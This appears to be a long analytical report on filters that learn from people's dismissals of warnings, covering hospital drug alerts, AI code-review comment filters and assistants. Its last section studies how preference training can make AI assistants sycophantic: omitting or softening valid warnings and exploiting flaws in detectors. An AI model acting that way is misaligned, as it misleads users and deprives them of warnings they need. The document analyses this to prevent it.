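Medicine has the best evidence on this question, because reviewers can check a patient's record to judge whether an override was appropriate. Poly and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 per cent across studies. In one of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues in 2014, clinicians treating outpatients overrode about half of 157,483 warnings. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of 600 overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate was 92 per cent for allergy warnings but only 12 per cent for warnings about patients with poor kidney function.

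A dismissal can therefore mean opposite things for different kinds of warning, even on the same ward. One of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed took place in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Staff there overrode 97.1 per cent of warnings about kidney function, and reviewers agreed with 87.5 per cent of the overrides they checked. Staff overrode only 2.3 per cent of warnings about drugs unsuitable for older people, but reviewers agreed with just 14.3 per cent of those overrides. The 14.3 per cent figure rests on only 21 cases, but the pattern makes sense, because when most warnings of a kind are good, most of the few dismissals are mistakes.

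A doctor can be right to override a valid warning. For example, the doctor may accept that two drugs interact, prescribe both because the patient needs them, and watch for side effects. Studies that judge only whether the override was appropriate therefore tend to overstate how many of the dismissed warnings were worthless.

Park and colleagues judged the warnings and the doctors' responses separately. They considered only 28 of the 382 warnings (7.3 per cent) clinically appropriate, but 353 of the responses (92.4 per cent) appropriate. Doctors overrode 355 warnings, of which 340 were poor, so about 96 per cent of the overrides were right. When most warnings are poor, a high rate like this is to be expected.

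But the doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 valid warnings. A filter that copied them perfectly would be right about 96 per cent of what it hid and would still have a miss rate of 54 per cent. The high success rate comes mostly from the shortage of valid warnings. A version of Bayes' theorem separates this from the evidence that the dismissal itself provides:

odds that a dismissed warning is valid = odds before the dismissal × (share of valid warnings dismissed / share of invalid warnings dismissed)

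In the Seoul sample, learning that a doctor had dismissed a warning lowered the chance that it was valid only from 7.3 to 4.2 per cent. Before any dismissal, the odds that a warning was valid were 28 to 354, or 0.079. Doctors dismissed 54 per cent of the valid warnings and 96 per cent of the invalid ones, so a dismissal multiplied those odds by about 0.56, to 0.044.

Even this modest amount of information came from reading patients' records. In the computer log, 7 per cent of the overridden warnings and 7.7 per cent of the accepted ones were valid, which is practically no difference. A filter would usually have only the log to learn from. The exact figures are uncertain because Park and colleagues deliberately chose kinds of warning that doctors often overrode, only 28 warnings were valid, and the reviewers did not agree very closely with one another.

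Dismissals are more often wrong where the warnings are better. The practices that Slight and colleagues studied had spent years removing unhelpful drug-interaction warnings. Reviewers judged 158 of 496 sampled overrides (32 per cent) inappropriate, most commonly because the combination could cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the clinicians who overrode the most warnings, so the rate among their colleagues may be lower. Still, as an organisation removes worthless warnings, dismissals of the remaining warnings probably become a less reliable guide to what else it can hide.

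### Harm after wrong dismissals

Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked for harm to patients, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. In the Boston intensive care units, reviewers identified 16.5 actual or possible injuries from drugs per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The reviewers who looked for injuries did not know how their colleagues had judged the overrides, which makes the comparison more convincing. But they found only 56 actual or possible injuries, and were sure the drug was responsible in only four cases.

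Other studies found little harm. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no injuries after 43 overrides of warnings about drugs that patients should not take together, though with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes an earlier retrospective study that identified seven injuries among more than 47,000 overrides. Injuries were more likely when the override was a mistake. Serious harm after any single dismissal is therefore rare, and an organisation could hide many valid warnings before anyone noticed the consequences.

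### What happens when a filter learns from raw feedback

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptRM*, compared what a filter learned from people's reactions against expert judgement. They worked with the code review system of a large internet company, where an AI program comments on possible faults in programmers' changes. Programmers can accept a comment, reject it as wrong or worthless, or ignore it. Yu and colleagues trained a language model on 74,876 of these comments, about a third with each response, to block poor comments before anyone saw them.

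To test the filter, senior engineers judged other comments, three voting on each, until they had 500 good ones and 500 poor ones. They counted a comment as poor if it was wrong or if the repair would take much more work than it was worth. A second test used comments on public software projects on GitHub. The filter's miss rate is the share of good comments it blocks.

| Filter | Poor comments blocked, company test | Good comments blocked, company test | Poor comments blocked, GitHub test | Good comments blocked, GitHub test |
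|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without this training | 31.0% | 12.8% | 30.6% | 9.8% |
| Trained on raw feedback | 73.0% | 34.8% | 78.0% | 39.2% |
| Trained on cleaned feedback, 100 expert labels | 50.8% | 15.8% | 48.6% | 13.8% |
| Trained on cleaned feedback, 1,000 expert labels | 48.2% | 13.0% | 42.4% | 9.6% |

Training on raw feedback made the filter much better at blocking poor comments but also raised the miss rate on the company's comments from 12.8 to 34.8 per cent. Yu and colleagues consider that intolerable, because a blocked comment may have described a serious fault. They attribute the problem to feedback that does not reflect a comment's quality. For example, programmers with a tight deadline ignore most comments, including some they should accept.

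Their cleaning method uses a small number of expert labels to correct a large number of unreliable ones:

1. Senior engineers label a small set of comments as good or poor. Yu and colleagues tried sets of 100 and 1,000.
2. The researchers build six training sets. In each, half the examples are rejected comments, labelled poor. The other half are labelled good and consist of accepted comments mixed with ignored ones. The ignored share rises from none in one set to 50 per cent in another, in steps of ten percentage points.
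3. They train a copy of the model on each set. Ignored comments often resemble rejected ones, so a model that has to treat many of them as good learns to block only the most obvious failures.
4. They try different combinations of these models. Under one voting rule, a comment counts as poor only if every model in the combination agrees. Under the other, a majority is enough.
5. They test each combination on the expert labels and choose the one that blocks the most poor comments for each good comment it blocks. It must block at least 40 per cent of the poor ones.
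6. The chosen combination relabels all the original feedback, and the researchers train the final filter on a balanced selection of the new labels.

The cleaned filter in the last row of the table, which used unanimous voting, blocked far fewer good comments than the filter trained on raw feedback, but it also let through more than half of the poor ones. Much of the improvement may come from blocking less overall, which usually means blocking fewer good comments. D-prime, a standard measure, estimates how well a test separates two groups, regardless of how cautious the test is. If the models' scores follow bell curves of equal width, d-prime on the company test is about 0.6 for the model without this training, 1.0 after training on raw feedback and 1.1 after training on cleaned feedback. By this estimate, training on raw feedback made the filter a good deal better at telling good comments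 from poor ones, and cleaning the feedback mainly made it more lenient. Yu and colleagues did not test whether a stricter requirement for blocking would have given the raw-feedback filter a similarly low miss rate.

The relabelling does not establish how often programmers were wrong to reject comments, because the labels depend on how lenient the combination of models is. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose a lenient one, unanimous voting. With 100 expert labels, it changed 70 per cent of rejected comments to good and labelled 84 per cent of ignored comments good. They interpret the result for ignored comments as a sign that programmers often tacitly accept comments they don't respond to. With majority voting and the same expert labels, the share of rejected comments that became good fell to 56 per cent. Experts would have to judge a random sample of the rejected comments to find out how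 many were good.

### Separating aversion from other causes

None of these studies measured how unpleasant a warning was for the person who dismissed it. Researchers have compared types of warning, levels of seniority and working conditions. For example, in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched staff prescribe on three heart wards in an English hospital, during ward rounds and at other times. The staff overrode 69 per cent of the 199 warnings observed. An observer may notice that someone is in a hurry, but cannot easily see whether they dislike a message.

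*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians overrode 30 per cent of the warnings for patients who break the drugs down most slowly and 39 per cent for those with a milder problem, so they took some account of the risk. Previous use made a much larger difference. Clinicians overrode 60 per cent of the warnings for patients who had taken such a drug before and about 4 per cent for those who had not.

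A clinician may override a drug warning because the patient has taken the drug before, which can be a good reason to think they tolerate it. A clinician who prescribed the drug last time may also be reluctant to hear that it was a mistake. Both explanations predict more overrides for patients with earlier prescriptions, and we can't tell them apart from the records. Asking the clinicians might not help either, because "Patient tolerated before" is a standard choice on the menus, and someone who dismissed the warning out of reluctance could select it and sincerely believe it.

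## How training on dismissals demotes unwelcome warnings

A filter that predicts dismissals can hide unpleasant warnings without measuring how unpleasant they are, because people dismiss some warnings for being unpleasant. Designers have built such filters in three main ways. Some filters block warnings that resemble ones people dismissed before, some predict how likely a person is to respond, and some are penalized for every dismissal.

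### Filters that compare warnings with dismissed ones

Greptile sells an AI program that reviews changes to software and comments on possible faults. In a talk in December 2024, co-founder Daksh explained why the company had to filter those comments. A proposal with 20 changes could attract 10 comments, and programmers began to ignore them all. Greptile went through past comments and classed about 19 per cent as good, 2 per cent as wrong and 79 per cent as "nits", true comments that the programmer did not care about.

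Greptile first told the language model to write fewer nits, but the model then wrote fewer critical comments as well. Showing the model examples of good and bad comments made matters worse, because it picked up on superficial features. The company also had a model score each comment's severity from 1 to 10 and removed those that scored below 7, but the scores were almost random.

The method that worked relied on the reactions of each customer's own programmers:

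1. The software turns each past comment into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It stores these separately for each team, with a note of how the team reacted.
2. When the model writes a new comment, the software compares its embedding with the stored ones.
3. If the new comment is very similar to at least three comments that programmers voted down, the software blocks it.
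4. If it is also very similar to three comments that they voted up, or has too few close matches of either kind, the software shows it.

Within two weeks, the share of comments that programmers acted on rose from 19 per cent to over 55 per cent. Much of what the filter blocked was probably as trivial as Daksh believed. But a rising share does not show how many useful comments the filter hid. Suppose the program writes 100 comments and programmers would act on 19 of them. A filter that shows 34 comments, including all 19, scores 56 per cent. A filter that shows only 18, including 10 of the 19, gets the same score but hides nine comments that programmers would have acted on.

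A filter that relies on similarity also applies the verdict on one comment to others on the same subject, even though some of them may be valid. For example, two comments may both be about a function that does not check its input. The first is wrong because another part of the program does the checking, while the second describes a real security hole. If programmers vote down three comments like the first, the filter may block the second. Upvotes on valid comments could prevent this, but programmers may be slow to upvote one that means redoing a week's work.

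Greptile has since changed its rule, which originally required someone to vote a comment down. According to Greptile's *Reducing Nitpicks*, the software now compares the first and last versions of each proposal to see which comments the programmer acted on. After a team has ignored a type of comment three times, the software stops making it, with exceptions for critical faults. It therefore treats silence as a dismissal, although silence reveals less than any other kind.

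The rival reviewer Bito also acts after three rejections of the same pattern, switching on a rule against similar suggestions in that programming language and codebase. Users can inspect and disable these rules, but praise for a good suggestion cannot offset the rejections because only negative feedback counts.

In Bito's own example, its employee Sushrut Mishra rejected a comment about how entries were numbered in a small expense tracker he had written. The tracker numbers each new entry by counting the existing ones, which can produce duplicates after someone deletes an entry. Mishra considered the comment technically sound but unnecessary because the program runs entirely in the user's browser. Running in the browser doesn't prevent duplicates, so if users can delete entries, he taught the filter to suppress a valid warning.

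AI assistants that remember their users' habits can similarly apply a preference too broadly. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on four simulated users over 99 sessions each. The users had preferences about matters such as when the assistant should contact them unprompted, and some preferences differed between work and personal life. Assistants that kept their memories in files chose the right behaviour more often than assistants with no memory, but they also applied preferences in the wrong context. Such an assistant might learn that someone wants no interruptions about routine work and then stay silent about a family problem.

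### Filters that predict a response

SmartCDS, the filter for shingles notices at NYU, hides a notice when the doctor seems unlikely to respond. Chen and colleagues counted any vaccine order or any action on the notice as a response, including overriding or postponing it. Only doing nothing counted against the notice, so a doctor who overrode it helped keep it on the screen.

The model weighted the doctor's own record of responses most heavily. Two patients who both needed the vaccine could get different treatment because one patient's doctor usually responded to the notice and the other's did not. The designers limited this risk by never hiding the notice at a patient's first primary care visit.

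Chen and colleagues report that the ratio of signal to noise almost doubled, from 23.4 to 46.1 per cent. They defined signal as notices doctors responded to and noise as notices doctors ignored. Hiding ignored notices raises this ratio whether or not the patients needed the vaccine. Vaccine orders, which barely changed during the trial, are better evidence because a doctor can order the vaccine without seeing the notice.

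A filter for drug warnings at University of Utah Health had a stricter safety limit. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes it in a review of ten hospital studies. Its developers used 3.48 million warnings from 2019 and required the filter to keep at least 99 per cent of those that clinicians had acted on. In simulation, the best model met this requirement while hiding 54.1 per cent of all warnings. The hospital had not put the filter into use, and only two of the ten studies had reached that stage.

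The 99 per cent limit applies only to warnings that people acted on. The published figures imply that clinicians acted on about 89 of every 1,000 warnings and dismissed the other 911. The filter would hide 541 of the 1,000, including about one that clinicians would have acted on. If 4.2 per cent of the dismissed warnings were valid, as in the Seoul emergency department, 38 of the 911 would be valid. A filter that hid valid and invalid dismissed warnings at the same rate would hide about 23 of those 38. The Seoul figure may not apply in Utah, but the calculation shows how a filter can meet a 99 per cent target and still hide many more valid warnings than the target suggests.

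The software company Atlassian uses a similar design to choose comments for its AI code reviewer. It trained a language model on more than 53,000 past comments, each labelled by whether the programmer later changed the line in question. The company calls this label the "ground truth". But the model reads only the comment, not the code, so it has to give two identically worded comments the same score even if one is right about its code and the other is wrong. Atlassian estimates that only about 45 per cent of comments from human reviewers lead to a change, so an unchanged line is weak evidence of a bad comment.

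Assistants can also make these predictions by counting. The design in Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants*, records how often a user wanted the assistant to speak or to stay silent at each time of day and during each kind of activity. It then estimates the chance that speaking is appropriate:

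estimate = (*n* + *k* × *u*) / (*N* + *k*)

Here *N* is the number of similar moments so far, *n* is how many of them suited the user, *u* is the user's overall rate, and *k* sets how much weight the overall rate gets. Say *u* is 30 per cent and *k* is 10. If one of ten similar moments suited the user, the estimate is 20 per cent, and if one of 100 did, it is under 4 per cent. The estimate stays closer to the user's overall rate when there is little feedback and moves toward the rate for similar moments as feedback accumulates.

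Wang and colleagues tested the assistant on simulated users, and it timed its messages much better than the strongest alternative. The simulated users gave feedback even when the assistant stayed silent, but a real person cannot give feedback on a warning they never knew about.

### Filters that pay a penalty for dismissals

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each result and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. *Quick Question* (Ho, Balaji and colleagues, 2020) used this method to decide when to send short questions to people's phones. The questions covered topics such as mood, diet and simple arithmetic, and none were warnings.

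Thirty people at an American university took part for five weeks. For half of them, a reinforcement learning program chose whether to send a question, based on information such as the time, the person's location and whether the screen was on. It gained points for each answer, and more if the answer was quick. It lost 0.1 points if the person ignored the question for an hour and 5 points if they dismissed it. The other half had a conventional program, which sent questions at random for three weeks and used the results to predict when people would answer.

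The penalty reduced dismissals to 3 per cent of the questions from the reinforcement learning program, compared with 6 per cent from the conventional one. Participants were also more likely to say they were available when they answered (73 per cent against 54 per cent), which suggests that the program had found better moments to ask. But because the penalty for an ignored question was so small, the program also learned to send many questions, which Ho and colleagues had not intended.

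A prompt answer earned about 1 point, so one dismissal cancelled out five answers. If people either answer at once or dismiss the question, sending it gains points on average only if they dismiss fewer than one in six. The same rewards, applied to warnings, would not penalize a program for staying silent about a real danger. They would teach it to withhold a kind of warning that people dismissed one time in five, even if every one was valid and people acted promptly on the rest.

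Ho and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for missing a high-priority notification. They also mention a participant who did not want to answer questions about diet because they made him self-conscious, and propose letting the program learn which questions each person prefers. That would be considerate in a survey, but in a system that sends health warnings, it could hide the warnings that people most dislike hearing.

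*PASK* (2026) gives a more general formula for an assistant that offers help without being asked. The assistant aims to maximise the value of its help minus a penalty for unnecessary or badly timed interruptions. Such a formula can give an unwelcome warning its full value if designers measure help by what happens to the user. If they measure both help and interruption by the user's reaction, a valid but unwelcome warning counts as little help and a large intrusion.

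### What makers disclose about current assistants

Makers of AI code reviewers are unusually open about what their filters learn from. Google is less specific about AI Inbox, a Gmail feature that picks out important messages. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* says the feature identifies important people from signals such as whom the user emails often, who is in their contacts and what relationships their messages imply. These signals are only examples, so it is unclear whether ignoring or deleting messages makes similar ones less prominent.

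Google's *Privacy in Gmail with Gemini* (2026) says that the company does not train its foundation models on personal emails. This privacy promise does not rule out personalized ranking, because a ranking system can adapt to one person's habits without changing the underlying model.

Alibaba's phone assistant, described in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), reads incoming notifications and discards those it classifies as low-value noise. It connects the rest to ongoing matters, such as a trip, and decides whether to propose a task, put it on a to-do list or suppress it. It considers urgency and consequences in that decision, which a filter trained only on dismissals would not do. However, the assistant also keeps a profile of the user's preferences and behaviour, and the results of past tasks affect what it does later. How it handles bad news will depend on how much weight it gives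 that history.

Some security products learn directly from analysts. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier system called AACT, which imitates analysts' past actions to close harmless warnings and pass on critical ones. Ndichu and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning system that orders the queue of warnings and is rewarded based on the outcomes of analysts' work. Makers of such systems often report that their systems miss few threats, but the figure depends on who decided what counted as a threat. If it is measured against the analysts' decisions, a threat that an analyst wrongly closed counts as a correct closure. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that a closed warning may get no further review, so the mistake may never be found.

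*REFINE* (2026) sets the strictest target, for an AI agent that learns to close false security warnings. The agent must catch every threat and, subject to that, be as accurate as possible. This is a much safer goal than minimising dismissals, but a test can enforce it only for threats that someone has correctly labelled.

### A worked example

None of these sources reports how often recipients dismissed valid warnings because they were unpleasant, so the following example of what a filter would do with such dismissals is invented. Suppose a company's software sends project managers 400 warnings a month. Of these, 300 are routine, such as notices of missing paperwork, and 100 are unwelcome, such as forecasts that a manager's own project will finish late.

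| | Routine | Unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 300 | 100 |
| Valid warnings | 120 (40%) | 70 (70%) |
| Valid warnings that managers dismiss | 24 (20%) | 49 (70%) |
| Invalid warnings that managers dismiss | 162 (90%) | 28.5 (95%) |
| Total dismissals | 186 (62%) | 77.5 (77.5%) |

The half warnings are averages. The company installs a filter that hides any class of warning with a dismissal rate above 70 per cent. The filter still shows the routine warnings but hides the unwelcome ones, although these are more often valid.

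The company's usual figures improve, with the number of warnings falling by 25 per cent and the dismissal rate falling from 65.9 to 62 per cent. But the filter has hidden 70 of the 190 valid warnings, a miss rate of 37 per cent. The valid share of the remaining warnings has also fallen, from 47.5 to 40 per cent. Hiding 100 warnings at random would have hidden only about 48 valid ones.

Managers would have dismissed 49 of the 70 valid warnings anyway, so the immediate loss is the 21 that they would have acted on. That is 18 per cent of all the valid warnings that managers acted on before the filter. The other 49 may also have had some value, as overridden warnings apparently did in the American kidney disease trial. A manager who closes a forecast in March may remember it in April, or a colleague may see it in the meantime.

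### When a filter hides the better warnings

For any class of warnings, let *v* be the share that are valid, *p* the share of valid warnings that people dismiss, and *q* the share of invalid ones that they dismiss. The dismissal rate *D* is then:

*D* = *v* × *p* + (1 − *v*) × *q*

Let *c* be the filter's cut-off, and let U and R stand for the unwelcome and routine classes. The filter hides the more valid class and keeps the less valid one when both of these are true:

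*v*(U) > *v*(R)

*D*(U) > *c* ≥ *D*(R)

Rearranging the first formula shows how this can happen:

*D* = *q* − *v* × (*q* − *p*)

Validity protects a class of warnings from demotion only to the extent that people dismiss its valid warnings less often than its invalid ones. The term *q* − *p* measures this difference. For routine warnings it is 70 percentage points, so a validity of 40 per cent lowers the dismissal rate by 28 points, from 90 to 62 per cent. For unwelcome warnings it is 25 points, so even a validity of 70 per cent lowers the rate by only 17.5 points, from 95 to 77.5 per cent.

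The next table changes one part of the example at a time and keeps the 70 per cent cut-off.

| Change to the example | Routine dismissed | Unwelcome dismissed | What the filter hides | Valid warnings lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 77.5% | Unwelcome | 70 of 190 |
| Managers treat unwelcome warnings just like routine ones | 62% | 41% | Nothing | 0 of 190 |
| Managers dismiss half of the valid unwelcome warnings | 62% | 63.5% | Nothing | 0 of 190 |
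| 95% of unwelcome warnings are valid | 62% | 71.3% | Unwelcome | 95 of 215 |
| Only 10% of routine warnings are valid | 83% | 77.5% | Both classes | 100 of 100 |

Without aversion, the dismissal rates rank the two classes correctly. Moderate aversion does no harm at this cut-off, but it would with a filter like SmartCDS, which ranks warnings and hides a fixed share of them. If managers dismissed half of the valid unwelcome warnings, a filter that had to hide a quarter of all warnings would hide the whole unwelcome class because its dismissal rate was 1.5 percentage points higher.

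Making the detector more accurate may not help. When 95 per cent of the unwelcome warnings are valid, the filter still hides them, so it hides more valid warnings than before. If people dismiss valid warnings of some kind more often than the cut-off allows, and invalid ones at least as often, the filter will hide that kind of warning however accurate the detector is.

The last row is more hopeful in one respect, because a company whose filter hid everything would soon raise the cut-off. At a cut-off of 80 per cent, the filter would hide only the routine warnings, losing 30 of the 100 valid warnings but keeping all the unwelcome ones. With the other numbers unchanged, dismissal rates put the classes in the right order whenever fewer than about 18 per cent of routine warnings are valid.

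Many real systems are well below that level, since only 7.3 per cent of the warnings in the Seoul sample were appropriate. A filter is therefore less likely to favour routine warnings over unwelcome ones when most routine warnings are worthless. The risk grows once an organisation has removed the worst routine warnings.

### Why more dismissals do not solve the problem

A designer who sees that people dismiss 77.5 per cent of some class of warnings cannot tell which of these two explanations is correct:

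- 70 per cent of the warnings are valid, and people dismiss most of the valid ones because they are unpleasant.
- 18 per cent of the warnings are valid, and people treat them like routine warnings, dismissing 20 per cent of the valid ones and 90 per cent of the rest.

Hiding the class would be a serious mistake under the first explanation and might be reasonable under the second. The dismissal rate is known, but it depends on three unknowns (*v*, *p* and *q*), and many combinations of them give the same rate, which statisticians call an identification problem.

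More data gives the designer a more precise estimate of how often people dismiss these warnings, but doesn't show why. The dismissal rate has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of about 4 percentage points with 100 warnings and about 0.04 points with a million. When Atlassian extended its reviewer to all of its own code, the share of comments that led to changes fell from about 40 to 33 per cent. The share recovered to about 40 per cent after the model was retrained on 53,000 comments instead of 10,000. The larger dataset made the model better at predicting what programmers would do, but not necessarily at judging whether the comments were right.

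A more powerful model has the same limitation. It can use the time of day, the wording and the recipient's history to divide warnings into smaller groups, but each group still has one dismissal rate and three unknowns. The smaller groups may greatly improve its predictions while leaving it unable to tell a group of false warnings from a group of unwelcome ones.

Clinicians at a large American hospital overrode 98.9 per cent of 101,492 drug allergy warnings in 2023. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* found that they overrode 98.5 per cent of those about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9 per cent of the others. With so much data, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to guide a filter, because almost any cut-off would hide both groups or neither. Many of the warnings were probably false, since patients'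 medication records showed that in 70 per cent of cases the patient had already received the drug. The overrides could not have provided that evidence.

The designer therefore needs a second signal that shows whether a warning was valid, regardless of how the recipient reacted. It can come from later events or from an expert, and it has to cover a random sample of all warnings, including dismissed ones. Recording whether the recipient acted on a warning does not provide this signal, because "acted on" is the opposite of "dismissed" and adds no information.

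A small sample can be enough. If an expert judges 50 of the unwelcome warnings in the example, about 35 (70 per cent) will be valid, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. This easily rules out the explanation in which only 18 per cent are valid. Comparing the expert's judgements with the managers' dismissals also gives estimates of *p* and *q*. The managers will have dismissed about 24 or 25 of the 35 valid warnings and 14 of the 15 invalid ones.

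This would not prove that managers dismissed valid forecasts for being unpleasant, since the managers may have been busy or unable to prevent the delay. But the designer can conclude that the filter should not hide these warnings without knowing why they were dismissed.

Other signals are weaker. Greptile's *Training the Learning System* asks programmers to add a short comment when they vote a warning down. A reason such as "the other function already checks this" is useful because someone can verify it, but "not relevant" adds little to the vote. Reactions from people with no stake in the warning can also help if they know enough to judge it. Rating how unpleasant each warning is would not be enough by itself, because people can dislike a warning and still be right that it is false.

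### Why ambiguous warnings suffer most

Some warnings leave little room for doubt, such as a notice that a payment has failed. Others are hard to judge from the warning alone, such as a security warning about activity that may be an employee's normal work. People can easily dismiss these ambiguous warnings in good faith. The true ones also look much like the false ones, so a filter that learns to hide the false ones will tend to hide the true ones too.

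An assistant meant to prevent distraction illustrates both problems. Users tell it what they intend to do, and it warns them when their activity does not seem to match. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025) explains that if a user marks a warning as incorrect, the software prompts its language model to analyse why the warning was inappropriate. The model writes a short correction, which the software adds to its instructions for the rest of the session. In one example, a user was searching YouTube for learning resources, and the model had to work out how the videos related to the user's work.

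The user in the example was right, but the request is written as if every user is. A person who has drifted into watching videos can reject the warning just as easily, and a capable language model can usually find some connection between a video and someone's work. The correction may then block later warnings about similar videos. It lasts only one session, which limits the damage.

A more precise filter can demote ambiguous warnings further. Suppose 20 of the 100 unwelcome warnings in the worked example are clear, and all of them are valid. The other 80 are ambiguous, and 50 of those are valid. Managers dismiss 6 of the clear warnings, 43 of the valid ambiguous ones and 28.5 of the invalid ones, for the same total of 77.5. A filter that separates the two kinds learns from dismissal rates of 30 per cent for clear warnings and 89 per cent for ambiguous ones.

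With a cut-off of 70 per cent, the extra precision helps, because the more precise filter keeps the clear warnings and loses 50 valid warnings instead of 70. With a cut-off of 80 per cent, the original filter would have kept the whole unwelcome class, because the class's overall dismissal rate is 77.5 per cent. The more precise filter hides all 80 ambiguous warnings, 50 of which are valid.

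## How approval ratings can teach AI assistants to soften bad news

An AI assistant that summarises documents, gives advice or sorts messages also affects which warnings a person sees. Suppose a manager asks for a summary of a long project report that forecasts a three-month delay. The assistant can omit the forecast or write that "the timeline may need some attention". An auditor can still find a filtered warning in a queue, but a warning omitted from a summary remains only in the full report, which the manager did not want to read.

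An assistant can report a delay gently and still state how long it will be and how likely it is. Gentle wording does harm when the reader can't tell that the project will be late or that they need to act.

Assistants can pick up both habits from *preference training*, in which their makers train them to produce the answers that people rate more highly or choose over others.

### How preference training works

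The maker starts with a language model that can already answer questions. In the usual method, preference training then has two stages:

1. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. From many such choices, a separate *reward model* learns to give any answer a score, called its reward.
2. The assistant writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

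A widely used formula links rewards to choices. If *d* is the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B, then:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer with one extra unit of reward wins 73 per cent of the time, and one with two extra units wins 88 per cent.

Paid raters usually make these choices, but some developers also train on user feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

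### When training makes omissions more common

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when preference training makes a behaviour more common. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for the method above. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy.

They analyse an ideal form of training, which changes the probability of each answer according to its reward:

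new probability = old probability × *e*^(*β* × *r*) / *Z*

Here *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of training. *Z* is the average of *e*^(*β* × *r*) over the starting model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Now let *g* be any measure of an answer that stays within fixed limits, such as 1 if the answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it does not. The theorem is:

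average *g* after training − average *g* before training = Cov(*g*, *e*^(*β* × *r*)) / *Z*

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So a behaviour grows exactly when it tends to go with high values of *e*^(*β* × *r*) among the starting model's answers.

Shapira and colleagues use the theorem to study agreement with false beliefs. Because it holds for any bounded measure, it also applies to leaving out a valid warning, although they do not make this application. Let *g* be 1 if an answer omits the warning and 0 if it includes it. Suppose 30 per cent of the starting model's answers omit the warning, and omission earns one extra unit of reward. The share of answers that omit it after training is:

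0.3 × *e*^*β* / (0.3 × *e*^*β* + 0.7)

This comes to 54 per cent at a training strength of 1 and 76 per cent at a strength of 2. The table compares this case with two milder ones.

| Answers that omit the warning at the start | How often raters prefer the omission | After training at strength 1 | After training at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | 54% | 76% |
| 30% | 55% | 34% | 39% |
| 1% | 73% | 3% | 7% |

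A slight preference for omission has a modest effect unless training is strong. Training also has few omissions to reinforce if the starting model almost always mentions the warning. The risk is greatest when the starting model mentions a warning only some of the time, which is probably most common with ambiguous warnings.

Raters may fail to prevent this even if they strongly object to some omissions. Suppose that nine in ten of the answers without the warning read smoothly, and that raters prefer each of these to an answer with the warning 60 per cent of the time. The remaining tenth are obviously careless and win only 1 per cent of the time. On average, answers that omit the warning get slightly less reward than answers that include it. Yet at a training strength of 1, the share of answers that omit it rises from 30 to 37 per cent, because training almost eliminates the careless omissions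 but makes the smooth ones more common. Average rewards reliably predict the direction of change only when training is weak.

The same theorem applies to mild wording. In that case, *g* could be the proportion of the warning's content that the answer leaves out, from 0 if it includes all of the content to 1 if it includes none.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreeing with the user. They took factual questions and added pressure from a user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question they generated 64 answers that gave in to the user and 64 that kept to the facts. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, publicly available reward models gave higher average scores to the answers that gave in. Generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score made agreement more common on those questions and less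 common on the rest.

Reward models therefore favoured the truth on most questions. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for valid warnings, so it is unknown how often omitting one raises the reward. Where it does, even simply picking the highest-scoring answer can make omissions much more common. If 30 per cent of answers omit the warning and all of them outscore those that include it, the highest-scoring of four answers will omit it 76 per cent of the time.

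### A penalty for leaving out the warning

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from growing. During training, the maker subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. To apply the correction to warnings, let *m*₁ be the average of *e*^(*β* × *r*) among the starting model's answers that omit the warning, and *m*₀ the average among those that include it. The penalty is:

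penalty = (1 / *β*) × ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀), or zero if this is negative

In the first example, a penalty of exactly one unit cancels the extra reward for omission at any training strength. In the example with smooth and careless omissions, the penalty is 0.3 units at a training strength of 1. In both examples, the share of answers that omit the warning returns to 30 per cent and goes no lower. A maker who considers 30 per cent too high needs a larger penalty or a better starting model.

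The penalty requires judging, for every training example, whether the source contains a valid warning and whether the answer conveys it. Validity is harder to judge. Shapira and colleagues tested questions with known answers, but nobody can check a forecast of a delay until the project ends. The maker therefore needs evidence from outcomes or experts, just as the designer of a filter does. Penalising every omitted warning, valid or not, would teach the assistant to repeat false alarms.

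Detecting whether an answer conveys the warning is also hard. Shapira and colleagues point out that an assistant can express a view through selective framing, that any practical detector will make mistakes, and that training may teach the assistant to exploit those mistakes. For example, a detector that searches for the word "delay" would accept "some delay is normal on projects of this size".

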